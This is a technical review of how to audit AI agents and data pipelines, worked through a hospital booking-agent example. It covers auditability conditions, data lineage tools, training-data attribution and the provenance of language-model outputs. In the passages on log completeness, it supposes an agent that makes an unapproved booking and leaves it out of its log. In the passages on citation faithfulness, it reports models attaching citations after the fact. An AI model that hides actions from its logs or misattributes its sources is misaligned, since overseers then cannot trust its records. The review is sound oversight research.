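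Most of these approaches were designed for another purpose, so the comparison counts against them less than it seems to. A benchmark that tests whether an agent is likely to behave safely, for example, does not need a chain of responsibility. The paper also gives its own framework full marks in all five columns, though the framework is a list of requirements and the others include working tools. It does not show a complete audit of a deployed system that met all the conditions. For the hospital, the table is more useful for showing that some of these approaches could complement each other. Observability traces would supply the agent's steps, for example, and an audit trail would supply the approvals and the protection.

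### Are five conditions enough?

Nian and colleagues argue that any sixth condition would be either part of the existing five or a constraint on how to meet them. They treat timeliness as part of policy checkability because they measure the delay between a violation and when the record reveals it. They argue that privacy limits what an organisation may collect but is not a component of auditability. They do not formally prove that the list is complete, and they accept that future agents could require additions.

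A more immediate problem is that the auditor in the hospital example can calculate a coverage of 36 out of 40 only by knowing that the agent took 40 actions, and the agent's log cannot show the actions it omits. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, proves this. For example, the agent's log could be identical on two mornings. On the first, a clerk approved every late booking. On the second, the agent also made a late booking without approval and did not log it. An auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict both times, so a verdict that the clerk approved every late booking would be wrong on the second morning. Signing the log does not help, because the signature would be valid on both mornings.

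The auditor therefore needs a second record that the agent and the team running it do not control. The hospital's calendar system could provide one if every appointment has to pass through it. The auditor could then compare the two records to find bookings missing from the log and log entries with no matching appointment. Zhao assumes that the second record is accurate and that the agent never invents an action, but these assumptions may not hold in a real hospital.

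A claim is easier to refute than to support. One unapproved late booking refutes the claim that a clerk approves every late booking, if the approval record for the period is complete. If the approval record for that hour was lost, Zhao would have the auditor call the booking undecidable, name the missing record and report the loss as a separate finding. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, because the booking may have been approved even though no record of the approval survives.

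Zhao also wants more evidence of an approval than a field marked "yes". In an invented case, an agent's chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no grant for that recipient and attachment. The confirmation shows only that someone clicked under the user's account. The hospital would likewise need an approval that names the patient and the date, preferably stored in a system the agent cannot write to. Even that would not show whether the clerk understood what they were approving.

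These additions make the existing conditions stricter. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) goes further with a rival list based on what readers do with a record. It argues that a reader should be able to explain a decision, know its limits, work it out again or see why that is impossible, and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses and tests each by removing it and checking whether a reader could still do all four. Several overlap with the five conditions, including who decided, on what material and under which rule. Others have no clear counterpart: why the matter needed a decision, what the result does not establish, what must stay true for it to hold, and where someone can challenge it.

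A record could meet all five conditions and show that the classifier ranked the late patient's letter "routine" under the current cut-off. The family doctor might still think "routine" meant that somebody had ruled out cancer, and the family might not know whom to ask for a second look. The five conditions may be enough for an auditor deciding whether a past action broke a specific rule, but they are less useful to the person who has to live with the decision or wants to contest it.

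Brandes also applied the questions to the format of a real public database, where online platforms explain their decisions to restrict content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The format covers four of the ten questions in full, two in part and four not at all. The missing four include what a decision depends on and how to challenge it. Platforms could have covered these in the free-text fields, but only 2 of 25 sampled statements addressed any of them. A language model did the coding and Brandes checked it, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

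Another weakness of counting fields, which particularly affects record fidelity, is that a field can be present but useless. Brandes put a single defect into each of 164 versions of three invented decision records, then ran a standard structural check on them. The check caught all 51 versions that lacked a required section and none of the other 113, which had defects such as empty answers or contradictory dates. Brandes chose the defects, so these figures do not predict how often real records fail, but they do show that a form can look complete and contain almost nothing. Further automatic checks can catch blank fields and contradictions, but no check that reads only the record can distinguish a true entry from a false one in the same format.

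### Rules that a program cannot check

The decidability result covers only what Nian and colleagues call structural policies, such as a requirement that a user approve a tool before the agent calls it. They exclude rules that depend on meaning, such as a ban on disclosing information that could identify a customer. "Treat patients fairly" also depends on meaning, so the result does not cover it. The rule does not specify which patients to compare, on what measure, or how large a difference is acceptable, and adding fields to the log would not settle those questions.

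Rules this vague are common. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety or security of agents. Of these, 61% contained no rules for the agent, and another 24% had only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Only 9% contained verifiable rules.

Simple software can often enforce a rule once the rule is specific. The same researchers examined 126 requirements for three kinds of agent and judged that fixed checks in ordinary code could enforce 93 of them (74%). The share was lower for an assistant that works with medical records, at 34 of 57 (60%), although language models had written those rules for the study. The requirements that such checks could not enforce concerned the agent's tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, and judgements that need common sense. Auditing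 differs slightly from enforcement, and an auditor may find the order of steps easier to check afterwards if the log has a separate timed entry for each step.

An organisation can also rewrite a vague rule as a precise one. Hong and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A program cannot reliably judge what counts as asking, but it can block the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation". Under that rule, a customer who asked for "my money back" would also be denied compensation.

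The hospital could do the same with fairness by requiring that the median wait for urgent patients from the poorest postcodes be no more than two days longer than the median for other urgent patients. An auditor could check this from the recorded postcodes, urgency and dates. But the hospital could pass even if its classifier consistently ranked women too low, and someone else could propose a different measure with equal justification, as in the COMPAS dispute. Passing is therefore only partial evidence of fairness.

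Many real rules mix both kinds of condition. For these rules, the method of Garg and colleagues is more useful than just labelling the rule "undecidable". Their program takes a log and a rule, checks the parts of the rule that the log has enough information to decide, and returns the rest, which they call the residual policy. As more information arrives, the program runs again on the residual policy. They proved that the program always finishes and that any fuller version of the log satisfies the original rule exactly when it satisfies the residual policy.

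They applied the method to HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information. One of their example policies requires an administrator in the records department to answer a patient's request for information at the earliest feasible time and within 30 days. A program can check the date and the administrator's role, but a person has to decide what was feasible and whether the message contained the right information. The researchers estimated that, of the 84 clauses in HIPAA about sending information, a program could settle every elementary condition in 17, at least 80% of the conditions in another 24, and fewer than 80% in the other 43.

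The remaining cases can differ in how well the missing information can be recovered later. An administrator may still be able to explain in June why a reply in March was not feasible, but if the hospital never stored a clerk's approval, investigators in June can only ask the clerk to remember it.

### Who chooses the rules, and when

This assumes that someone has written the rules before engineers fix the fields. Nian and colleagues take the set of rules as given and leave the choice of relevant actions to each deployment, which gives the operator a good deal of influence over the scores. If the hospital dropped the four rules that need an approval field, its maximum share of decidable rules would rise from 0.6 to 1.0 without any change to the log. An auditor should therefore ask for the list of rules, and ask who removed any, before giving much weight to the percentage.

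Zhao recommends that the auditor and the operator agree on how to decide a claim before anyone examines the records. They would specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records to be used and who writes them, and what would count for or against the claim. This stops either side from adjusting the test to suit the result, but they may agree too late to change what the records contain. If a regulator introduces a rule in September that covers approvals since March, the hospital cannot go back and add a field it did not record for those six months of bookings.

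Listing the likely rules for one narrow task is more practical than recording everything in case a future rule needs it, which would put patients' privacy at risk. Hong and colleagues found that the benchmarks with general, verifiable rules were all for agents with a specific job, whose tools and tasks are limited enough to consider in advance. The booking agent is one such agent, and the people who would later question its decisions, including clinicians and patients, could help write the list.

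Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card to make gaps visible earlier. It would state which actions and phases a system records, which rules a program can check, how much of the chain of responsibility is available, what protects the record, and what happens if logs go missing. If the hospital published the card before switching on the agent, a clinician could notice that the log had no approvals field while there was still time to add one.

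## Tracing data through collection and preparation

The hospital should declare on such a card how closely it can follow a letter through its own data. Lineage is the part of provenance that covers how data passes from one transformation to the next. Tools record lineage at three levels of detail, and an organisation could express any of them in the PROV model.

| Level | What the tool stores | What an auditor can ask | Cost |
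|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The tables each run of a program read and wrote | Which program produced this table, and from what? | A short message per run |
| Row | The input rows behind each output row | What became of this letter? | Grows with the number of rows |
| Cell | The input values behind each output value | Which entries went into this number? | Can take more space than the data, and slows the program |

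### Dataset lineage cannot show a deleted letter

OpenLineage, an open standard for lineage records, works mainly at the dataset level. A program sends one message when a run starts and another when it finishes. In OpenLineage's *Example Lineage Events*, a start message gives the time, an identifier for the run, the name of the job ("process_taxes") and the table it read. The hospital's messages might show that the duplicate remover ran on 20 March, read the table of scanned letters and wrote the table of unique letters. These messages would help an engineer find every table that depends on a faulty one, but they would look the same whether or not the program had deleted the urgent letter.

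OpenLineage also has optional fields for a dataset's version, its quality metrics and the links between columns. If the metrics showed 400 letters going in and 389 coming out, the auditor would know that 11 were missing, but not which ones. Column links don't identify individual patients either, and some services limit them. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate with OpenLineage*, its lineage service skips the column-level information in any message with more than 1,500 column links. A table with 40 columns, each calculated from the same 40 inputs, would exceed that limit with 1,600 links.

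Large companies accept this lack of detail because of their scale. *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (Abramyan, Ala'anzy and Saeed, 2026) describes Meta's lineage system, which follows data through graphs with billions of nodes but deliberately records nothing below the dataset level.

### Following four letters through a script

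Row-level lineage can show what happened to the letter. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao, 2025) presents TensProv, a tool that stores this lineage in tensors, which are grids of numbers with two or more dimensions. For a step with one input table, T[o, i] = 1 if output row o came from input row i, and 0 otherwise. A step that combines two tables needs a third dimension.

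Suppose the hospital's script receives four letters. Letter 1 is a routine referral for patient A, letter 2 has no readable patient number, letter 3 concerns patient B, and letter 4 is the urgent referral for patient A. The script filters the letters, joins them to the patient register to add ages, removes duplicates, and fills in missing ages (imputation). In the register, patient B is row 1 and patient A is row 2.

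| Step | What the script does | Cells equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter (F) | Drops letter 2 | F[1,1], F[2,3], F[3,4] |
| Join (J) | Adds each patient's age from the register | J[1,1,2], J[2,2,1], J[3,3,2] |
| Deduplication (D) | Drops row 3, the urgent letter, because it resembles row 1 | D[1,1], D[2,2] |
| Imputation (M) | Fills in patient B's missing age | M[1,1], M[2,2] |

TensProv captures these links by wrapping tables from pandas, a widely used Python library, to intercept each operation. A filter in pandas keeps the original row labels, so the tool only has to compare the labels before and after. Deduplication can work the same way because it also just removes rows. A join does not keep the labels, so TensProv first adds a unique identifier to every row of both tables, then reads the matching pairs from the result.

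Imputation needs more care because its tensor links each row only to its own earlier version, while the missing age may be filled with the average of the whole column. In this example, patient B would get patient A's age, and the tensor would show no link between them. Belhajjame and colleagues therefore call imputation a contextual operation and keep a copy of its entire input so that someone can recalculate the value later.

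The auditor runs a forward query to find out what happened to letter 4. In F, input 4 leads to output 3, and in J, row 3 leads to row 3. In D, the column for input 3 contains only zeros, so deduplication removed the letter. A backward query from the first row of the final table leads through M, D and J to letter 1 and to patient A's entry in the register. It never reaches letter 4, so an auditor who started from the late appointment would find only the routine letter and might conclude that the family doctor had never sent an urgent one.

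The zeros show that the script dropped the letter, but not why. To find out, the hospital needs a deletion record that identifies the letter the dropped one matched, the similarity score and the cut-off. *Pandas for Reproducible Data Analysis* (2026) lists simple versions of such records among the usual outputs of a well-run script: a dropped-row report after cleaning and an unmatched-key report after a join. The second matters because a join can also lose letters, for instance when a new patient is not yet in the register.

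An auditor can also combine the tensors from all the steps into one that links the script's first input directly to its final output. Belhajjame and colleagues suggest using the combined tensor to check that every row in a finished dataset came from someone who had consented.

TensProv was tested on three public datasets, and its memory use was compared with that of an earlier tool by Chapman and colleagues, which records the provenance of every cell separately.

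| Pipeline | Input rows | Steps | TensProv | Earlier tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 4 | 0.36 MB | 187.38 MB |
| COMPAS | 7,214 | 7 | 3.52 MB | 218.98 MB |
| Census | 32,561 | 5 | 10.44 MB | 4,012.38 MB |

Capture added less than two seconds to each pipeline's run time, and queries on the census data took milliseconds. In a separate test, the links for a join of 2.4 million rows with 2.6 million took up 14.58 MB, and a query took about 0.04 seconds. The earlier tool could not process a join of that size.

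The hospital's 10,000 letters a month are fewer than the rows in the census data, so storage should not stop it from keeping row-level links. But TensProv is meant for developers who are still building a pipeline, and it holds those links in working memory. To answer a question eight weeks later, the hospital would have to save both the tensors and the letters that the row numbers refer to.

### Tracing single values

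A tool can often narrow row links to cells without storing a link for every cell. For a step that drops columns, TensProv adds a short string of bits, such as 10011, meaning the step kept the first, fourth and fifth of five columns. Together, the row link and the string identify the original cell.

This works only if the tool knows what the operation does to rows and columns. *Fast Capture of Cell-Level Provenance in Numpy* (Zhao and Krishnan, 2025) describes a more general approach for NumPy, a Python library for calculating with arrays. Each cell stores its value and a list of the cells it came from. Each entry in the list is three 32-bit integers (12 bytes), one for the array and two for the position. When NumPy changes the sign of a number, the new cell gets a copy of the original cell's list, and when it adds two numbers, the new cell gets both lists.

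The lists can grow quickly. The list for one number, the average of 1,000 cells, has 1,000 entries and takes up 12,000 bytes. Operations that treat each cell separately ran up to 5 times slower with tracking than without it, and those that combine a whole row or column ran up to 44 times slower. Still, the added time was under 50 seconds for an operation on about 100 million cells. Storage may be the harder problem, since an audit trail has to last for years. *Compression and In-Situ Query Processing for Fine-Grained Array Lineage* (2024), which describes the system that the NumPy tool belongs to, says that stored lineage may often be larger than the data itself, although its repetitive patterns compress well.

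Even a complete list of source cells does not show how the program combined them. CompProv, a tool by Abramyan and colleagues, therefore records every arithmetic operation so that an auditor can repeat a calculation without seeing the original program. This would suit a bank checking a fund's value better than a hospital looking for a lost letter. The hospital would probably need only row-level links for every letter and cell-level links for a few important numbers, such as the inputs to the urgency score.

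### Where the links break

Most preparation scripts use more than one library. When a table passes from pandas to NumPy, for example, NumPy replaces the column names with numbers. A developer who picks the wrong number could mistake a patient's postcode for their age. A companion proposal, *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations* (Zhao, 2025), outlines XProv, a system that would treat tables, spreadsheets and arrays as arrays with labelled positions. It would also tag each library function with the kinds of links it can produce, such as "one output cell for each input cell".

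XProv would distinguish direct from indirect influence. If a script drops every row with an empty cell, a patient's recorded age indirectly influences the number of children recorded in the same row. The age does not determine that number, but if it had been empty, the script would have dropped the whole row. This distinction would help an auditor ask why a row was kept. But the definition starts from a value in the output, and a deleted letter leaves no value there, so the hospital would still need its record of deletions.

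XProv is still a proposal. It would run unfamiliar functions on varied examples and infer the pattern. Zhao points out that no finite set of examples can prove the pattern of a function whose workings are hidden, because the function might behave differently on the next input. An auditor would therefore need to know which links a tool had observed and which it had inferred.

Tools can also stop working when the software around them changes. Belhajjame and colleagues could not run an earlier lineage tool, MLInspect, with Python 3.13.2. If a tool misses a step, researchers may not be able to reconstruct it later. Abramyan and colleagues tried to reconstruct a published calibration of a measuring instrument but could not recover seven of its thirteen inputs from the published record.

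People can bypass the script altogether. *Extending DBLog-Based Incremental Snapshots to Handle Orphan Rows in CDC Pipelines* (2026) examines tools that continually copy changes from one database to another, and explains how the copy ends up with rows that the source lacks. Someone may have written a manual fix straight into the copy, restored the copy from an old backup, or left the connection down until the source had discarded its log of deletions. The paper proposes "statements of absence", which certify that a row was missing from the source at the time of a particular read. At the hospital, such a statement could expose a row that a clerk had typed into the wrong table, but it would not identify the clerk.

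Aggregation, by contrast, preserves the links but makes them useless. If the hospital replaces the letters with a monthly average waiting time, that average depends on all 10,000 letters, so a backward query returns every one of them. Splitting and regrouping need not lose information this way. *RayOrch* (2026) describes an engine for preparing training data that tracks which parts belong to which original, and in what order, so a six-page letter could be split for scanning and correctly reassembled.

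A high share of traced rows also doesn't guarantee that the trace covers the right ones. *Empty Intersection* (2026) describes a check that accepted only rows from a registered program that declared how it produced them. It accepted 191,550 of 194,620 rows, or 98%, and rejected the other 3,070 because their producer was not registered. Some data files had no producing code to register. Yet the two decisions the records were meant to support used only 32 rows, all of which passed, and neither decision changed. An auditor at the hospital should likewise check that the trace includes the late patient's letter before relying on the percentage.

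### Web text with no known source or licence

The hospital knows where its letters come from, but the supplier of its language model probably trained it partly on text from the web, and the source and licence of such text often went unrecorded from the start. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) tried to reconstruct this information for 1,858 text datasets used to refine language models, with legal and AI experts guiding the annotation.

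Few developers make their data easy to trace. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Trust the Label* that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, declare their training data. Among those that do, the researchers traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Where all three declared one, permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse, were kept through to the application in 95.1% of cases. Each category of licence with obligations, such as sharing any derived work on the same terms, was kept in fewer than 7%.

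These figures concern labels, and a label that survives may still be wrong. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under a permissive licence that its distributors had no right to grant. Anthropic was among the companies that trained models on it. In a case against Anthropic, a US federal court accepted the training as fair use, but not the company's acquisition and storage of pirated copies, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Liability depended on how the company had obtained the books, so a record of what it did with them would not have been enough to judge the case.

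A label may also lack the documents that give it legal force. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, an earlier audit by the same group (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), found that 96.5% of permissively labelled datasets did not include the required licence text. Developers can do better by checking sources during collection. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), researchers assembled eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, partly by filtering datasets with the Data Provenance Initiative's tools. Repairs to existing records could also start with a few popular datasets, because the top 10% of datasets without a licence accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model trained on unlicensed data declared a licence of its own.

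### Why lineage ends at training

Even perfect records of collection and preparation stop at the finished training set. During training, each batch of rows slightly changes many of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, and later batches change the same weights again. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing the Data Trail* that the weights do not link back to the training data. A cell-level tool would have to link almost every weight to almost every row. Those links would be accurate but no more useful than the backward query on the hospital's monthly average.

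Researchers therefore try to estimate which rows mattered. The ideal test would be to remove one row, retrain the model and see what changed, but a classifier trained on 100,000 rows would need 100,000 retrainings. Influence functions approximate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

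Here z is a training row, z′ is the output under investigation, θ* is the trained weights, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts something. Each gradient ∇L shows how small changes in the weights would affect the loss on that item. H, the Hessian, describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. A high score means that removing z should make the model less likely to produce z′. If z′ is the late patient's low ranking, the highest-scoring rows are those that supposedly led the classifier to rank such patients low.

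The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks, and H is too large to invert for a language model, so researchers use approximations. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three of these on small language models. They trained one model on all the data and another without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. For facts that only the first model had learned, they checked whether the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the removed group. At best, 35% of those sentences did. The figure rose to as much as 86% for one grammatical pattern, and many of the other high-scoring sentences were indirectly relevant. The scores can therefore suggest where to look, but the researchers warn that the scores could also lead to unwarranted blame.

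Repetition in the training data makes attribution harder. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a language model invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. A method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact had only one, but found fewer than 10% of the right documents when each fact had 50. This is a serious weakness for the hospital, where the same extraction error might appear in thousands of training rows. Removing any one row would change almost nothing, even if together they had caused the low ranking.

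Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the way the methods average scores over a whole document, when only a few words may contain the fact. The usual loss also gives little weight to words that the model already predicts confidently. Its gradient is (1 − p) times that of an alternative called negative log-odds, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct word, so at p = 0.99 it is a hundredth as large. Depending on the method, switching to negative log-odds and counting only the highest-scoring words increased the share of correct documents found by between 35 and 72 percentage points. However, the tests covered only one-word answers, and a simple keyword search also did well on them.

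Different methods can also point to different rows. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. The auditor and the hospital should therefore agree on a method before seeing any scores, and use it only to find suspect rows. The hospital's classifier is fairly small, so they could then remove all the suspect rows together and retrain it several times to account for chance in training. If the late patient's ranking were consistently higher than after retraining on all the rows, that would be much better evidence than the scores. The hospital cannot do this for its supplier's language model because it has neither the training data nor the means to retrain the model.

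## Tracing what a language model did to each record

The hospital can still examine what its supplier's language model did with a particular letter, because the hospital has the letter, the instruction and the resulting row. Row-level lineage links the late patient's row to the right letter, but the auditor still has to find out which sentences the model relied on and whether it would produce the same row again.

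### Data operations in plain language

*Semantic Operators* (2024) introduced a general way to describe steps that follow plain-language instructions. It calls these steps semantic operators and also introduced LOTUS, a system that runs them. The main operators mirror ordinary database operations.

| Operator | Example at the hospital | Model calls in the simplest version |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Keep the letters that mention a suspected cancer | One per letter: 10,000 |
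| Map | List the diagnoses in each letter | One per letter: 10,000 |
| Join | Match each letter to suitable clinics from a list of 40 | One per pair: 400,000 |
| Aggregate | Summarise the month's referrals | Several rounds that merge partial summaries |

Making so many model calls is expensive, so the systems take shortcuts that an auditor needs to know about. In a LOTUS filter, a small model first scores every row. LOTUS keeps rows above an upper threshold, drops those below a lower one and sends only the rest to the main model. It sets the thresholds on a sample so that the result should closely match the main model's choices. In their tests, the researchers set a target of 90% accuracy and allowed a 20% chance of missing it. The guarantee covers only agreement with the main model, which may itself be wrong.

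Other systems change the pipeline itself. *A Declarative System for Optimizing AI Workloads* (2024) describes Palimpzest, which turns a short program into many possible plans, estimates the cost, time and quality of each, and picks one to suit the user. Shankar, Chambers and colleagues (2024) put accuracy first in *DocETL*. They worked with journalists searching for misconduct in police files that often ran to hundreds of pages. DocETL uses language-model agents to rewrite a difficult step, for example by splitting a long file into chunks, and to test the alternatives on sample data. If an output fails a check the user has written, DocETL tries again.

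Some rows may not get a model call. *SemReuse* (Tran-Truong, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares a new filter with earlier ones and uses their results to provisionally accept or skip rows. At the hospital, the main model might read one letter, a small model might reject the next, and a stored answer to last week's question might decide a third. The finished table would look the same in each case, so the hospital should record which method decided each row.

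The choice of method can greatly affect both cost and quality. In *SemBench* (2025), a comparison of such systems, Palimpzest's joins cost $3.29 and scored 0.703 for quality. A cheaper method cut the cost to $0.14 but scored only 0.487.

### Why database lineage stops at the model call

A database filter such as "age over 65" has one meaning and gives the same result every time. Lineage tools rely on this to follow values through known operations. An instruction to a language model such as "List every diagnosis" is much less definite, because it doesn't specify whether to include a suspected cancer or a broken wrist from 1998. *Semantic Operators* calls the behaviour of operators based on such instructions "inherently ambiguous and imprecise".

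The operation is also opaque. A DocETL pipeline file specifies the operator type, input, prompt and output format, but not how the model got from a two-page letter to three words in a table. A lineage tool can record that the row came from the letter, but it has no formula for tracing the row back to a particular sentence. Finally, the model may give a different answer when given the same letter again, so an auditor cannot assume that repeating the step will reproduce the original result.

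### Finding a passage that reproduces the answer

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) presents BLIP, a tool that works backwards from a model's answer. It looks for a small part of the input text from which the same model, given the same question, produces the same answer.

Let the text be a sequence of sentences T = ⟨s₁, …, sₙ⟩, let Q be the question, and let A = L(T, Q) be the answer of model L. A selection of sentences P, in their original order, is a verifiable provenance if

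I(L(P, Q), A) = True

where I tests whether two answers are identical or mean the same thing. For free text, a language model makes this judgement. The whole letter always passes, so BLIP looks for a minimal provenance, meaning that removing any one sentence would change the answer.

Trying every combination of sentences in a 40-sentence letter could take 2⁴⁰ model calls, or about a trillion. Removing one sentence at a time from the full text is possible but slow. On scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as the original question.

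BLIP saves time by working in two phases. In the pruning phase, it divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by their similarity to the question and answer. It gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on until the model produces the original answer. If about eight blocks are not enough, it switches to a binary search over the ranked list. In the refinement phase, it removes sentences from the end of the remaining passage and keeps each deletion that leaves the answer unchanged. For longer passages, it deletes one sentence, then two, then four, and returns to one after a failed deletion. It repeats the process until it can't remove any more sentences.

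Suppose a language model reads a 40-sentence letter and produces the row "suspected bowel cancer, iron deficiency". Sentence 13 mentions the cancer and sentence 5 the deficiency. When the model is rerun on only the top-ranked block, sentences 13 and 14, it produces only the cancer. Adding the next block, sentences 5 and 6, reproduces both diagnoses. BLIP then tries deleting each of the four sentences. Sentences 14 and 6 can be removed without losing a diagnosis, but 13 and 5 cannot, and a second pass confirms this. The process takes eight model calls on very short texts, and a clerk can then check the row against two sentences instead of 40.

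Lin and colleagues tested BLIP on 500 questions from each of five collections. They compared it with retrieving the 10% of the text most similar to the question, and with asking GPT-4o which sentences had contributed to the answer. They measured accuracy as the share of passages that reproduced the original answer.

| Collection | Retrieved 10% | GPT-4o asked | BLIP | BLIP's passage, as share of text | Cost of BLIP, relative to original question |
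|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper (scientific papers) | 0.78 | 0.65 | 1 | 3.3% | 1.3 |
| NL_DEV (Wikipedia) | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1 | 4.6% | 1.1 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 0.55 | 0.79 | 1 | 7.9% | 1.1 |
| CUAD (contracts) | 0.62 | 0.71 | 1 | 2.8% | 1.4 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 0.49 | 0.76 | 1 | 11.3% | 1.2 |

The researchers describe BLIP as over 30% more accurate than the best alternative. This is a relative figure, since BLIP scored 100% and GPT-4o averaged about 74%. BLIP's score is perfect because it keeps only passages that pass the test, but the test can be wrong. In the researchers' check on pairs of sentences with known labels, language models judged equivalence correctly about 94% of the time. A model that treated "cancer" and "suspected cancer" as equivalent would approve the wrong passage.

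A test on tables is more informative, because the researchers knew which rows held the answer. BLIP found exactly those rows for 96% to 100% of questions, depending on the dataset and difficulty, while three language models asked to identify the rows did so for 58% to 83%. Those models are older, and current ones may do better. In a small study, eight people rated the usefulness of BLIP's passages at 4.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.1 for retrieved text.

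The cost of BLIP seems manageable for the hospital. Running it on every letter would roughly double the hospital's spending on extraction, while running it only on urgent cases and a random sample would add much less.

### Omissions and longer pipelines

BLIP is less help with an omission, which is the fault the auditor suspects in the late patient's case. If the model left out the cancer and wrote only "iron deficiency", BLIP would return the sentence about iron deficiency. If the row said "no diagnosis", almost any sentence without a diagnosis might reproduce it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness with negation and calculations such as averages. For example, the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so the single number 3 would count as a minimal provenance. To investigate an omission, the auditor could give the model only the sentence that mentions cancer. If the model then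 extracts the diagnosis, something in the rest of the letter probably interfered.

The minimal passage BLIP finds may not be the smallest one possible. Sometimes one sentence is enough for the answer, adding a second changes it, and adding a third restores it. BLIP works by removing sentences from a larger passage, so it could stop at three because going down to two changes the answer. In the researchers' tests, at least 96% of tasks on average had a sequence of gradual deletions that avoided this problem.

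A larger limit is that BLIP explains only one model call at a time. If LOTUS summarises 10,000 letters in rounds, BLIP can trace the final summary to sentences in the partial summaries, but not directly to the letters. An auditor could repeat the search at each round, but the letters found this way might not reproduce the final summary if the whole pipeline ran on them alone. Lin and colleagues leave longer workflows to future research.

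*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing an agent's action back through earlier steps. The method starts from a specific question, because different parts of an action can have different sources. When an agent cancels a flight, for example, the airline's policy may explain why it cancelled, while the customer's message supplied the booking number. Three small models rank the earlier steps, and if they disagree, a larger model chooses among the leading candidates. The system found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model. An auditor could use it to decide where to look first, but it would point to the wrong step in more than a third of cases.

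### Sufficient text may not be what the model used

A passage can reproduce an answer without being the reason the model gave it. If a letter mentions suspected cancer in both its opening and closing lines, either could be enough, and BLIP may return the first when the model relied on the second, or on both. In a more troublesome example from Lin and colleagues, someone asks when a paper was published, and a citation of a different paper from the same year reproduces the right answer without supporting it. BLIP can therefore search for several separate passages. Looking for five raised the cost from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that of the original question.

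The model may also draw on what it learned in training. It might read "takes metformin" and write "type 2 diabetes", although the family doctor never stated that diagnosis. BLIP would probably return the sentence about metformin, which would at least let a clerk see that the model inferred the diagnosis.

Asking the model for citations takes fewer resources but gives weaker evidence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a correct citation, whose source supports the statement, from a faithful one, whose source also helped cause the model to make that statement. A model can answer from memory and then attach a document that happens to agree. The paper reports this in up to 57% of citations.

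In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with smaller models and stricter controls. They took four consecutive words from a model's answer, added them to a passage it had not cited, and asked the same question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about the actor. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, even though the article was still available.

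The citation moved to the altered passage in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia text, and in 3% on a set about other web pages. Three models trained further to find correct answers did no better, probably because that training did not reward accurate citations. These results show that a correct-looking citation can depend on a superficial match of words, but the percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier 57% because the models and the counting method differed.

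Attribution scores measure influence more directly. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random sets of sentences and measure how the probability of the original answer changes. They then fit a simple formula,

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ

where p is the probability of the answer, b is a constant, and vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is absent. The weight wᵢ becomes that sentence's score. In one example, 32 trials were enough for a text of 98 sentences. If the model misread "excluded" as "suspected", this method could identify the misread sentence, while a search for supporting evidence might find nothing. But it needs the answer's probability, which the hospital's supplier may not provide.

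Repetition makes the scores hard to interpret, as it does with training rows. If a tool removes one sentence at a time, two sentences that both mention the cancer may each score close to zero because the other remains. A sentence can also score low because the model learned the same information in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared scores before and after teaching models the relevant material. For one model, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical. They regard this as a failure, because the passage still supports the answer. One could argue instead that the score correctly shows that the model no longer needs the passage. Either way, a low score does not prove that a sentence was irrelevant.

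The hospital is best served by using I/O tests and scores together as evidence, because BLIP gives a clerk something short to check, and removing sentences from the full letter tests whether they affected the answer.

### Rerunning a step months later

All these tests except plain citations require the auditor to run a model again, and BLIP's definition requires it to be the same model. The hospital therefore has to keep more than the letter and the row.

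| What to store | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and any identifier for the provider's system | One product name may cover several versions |
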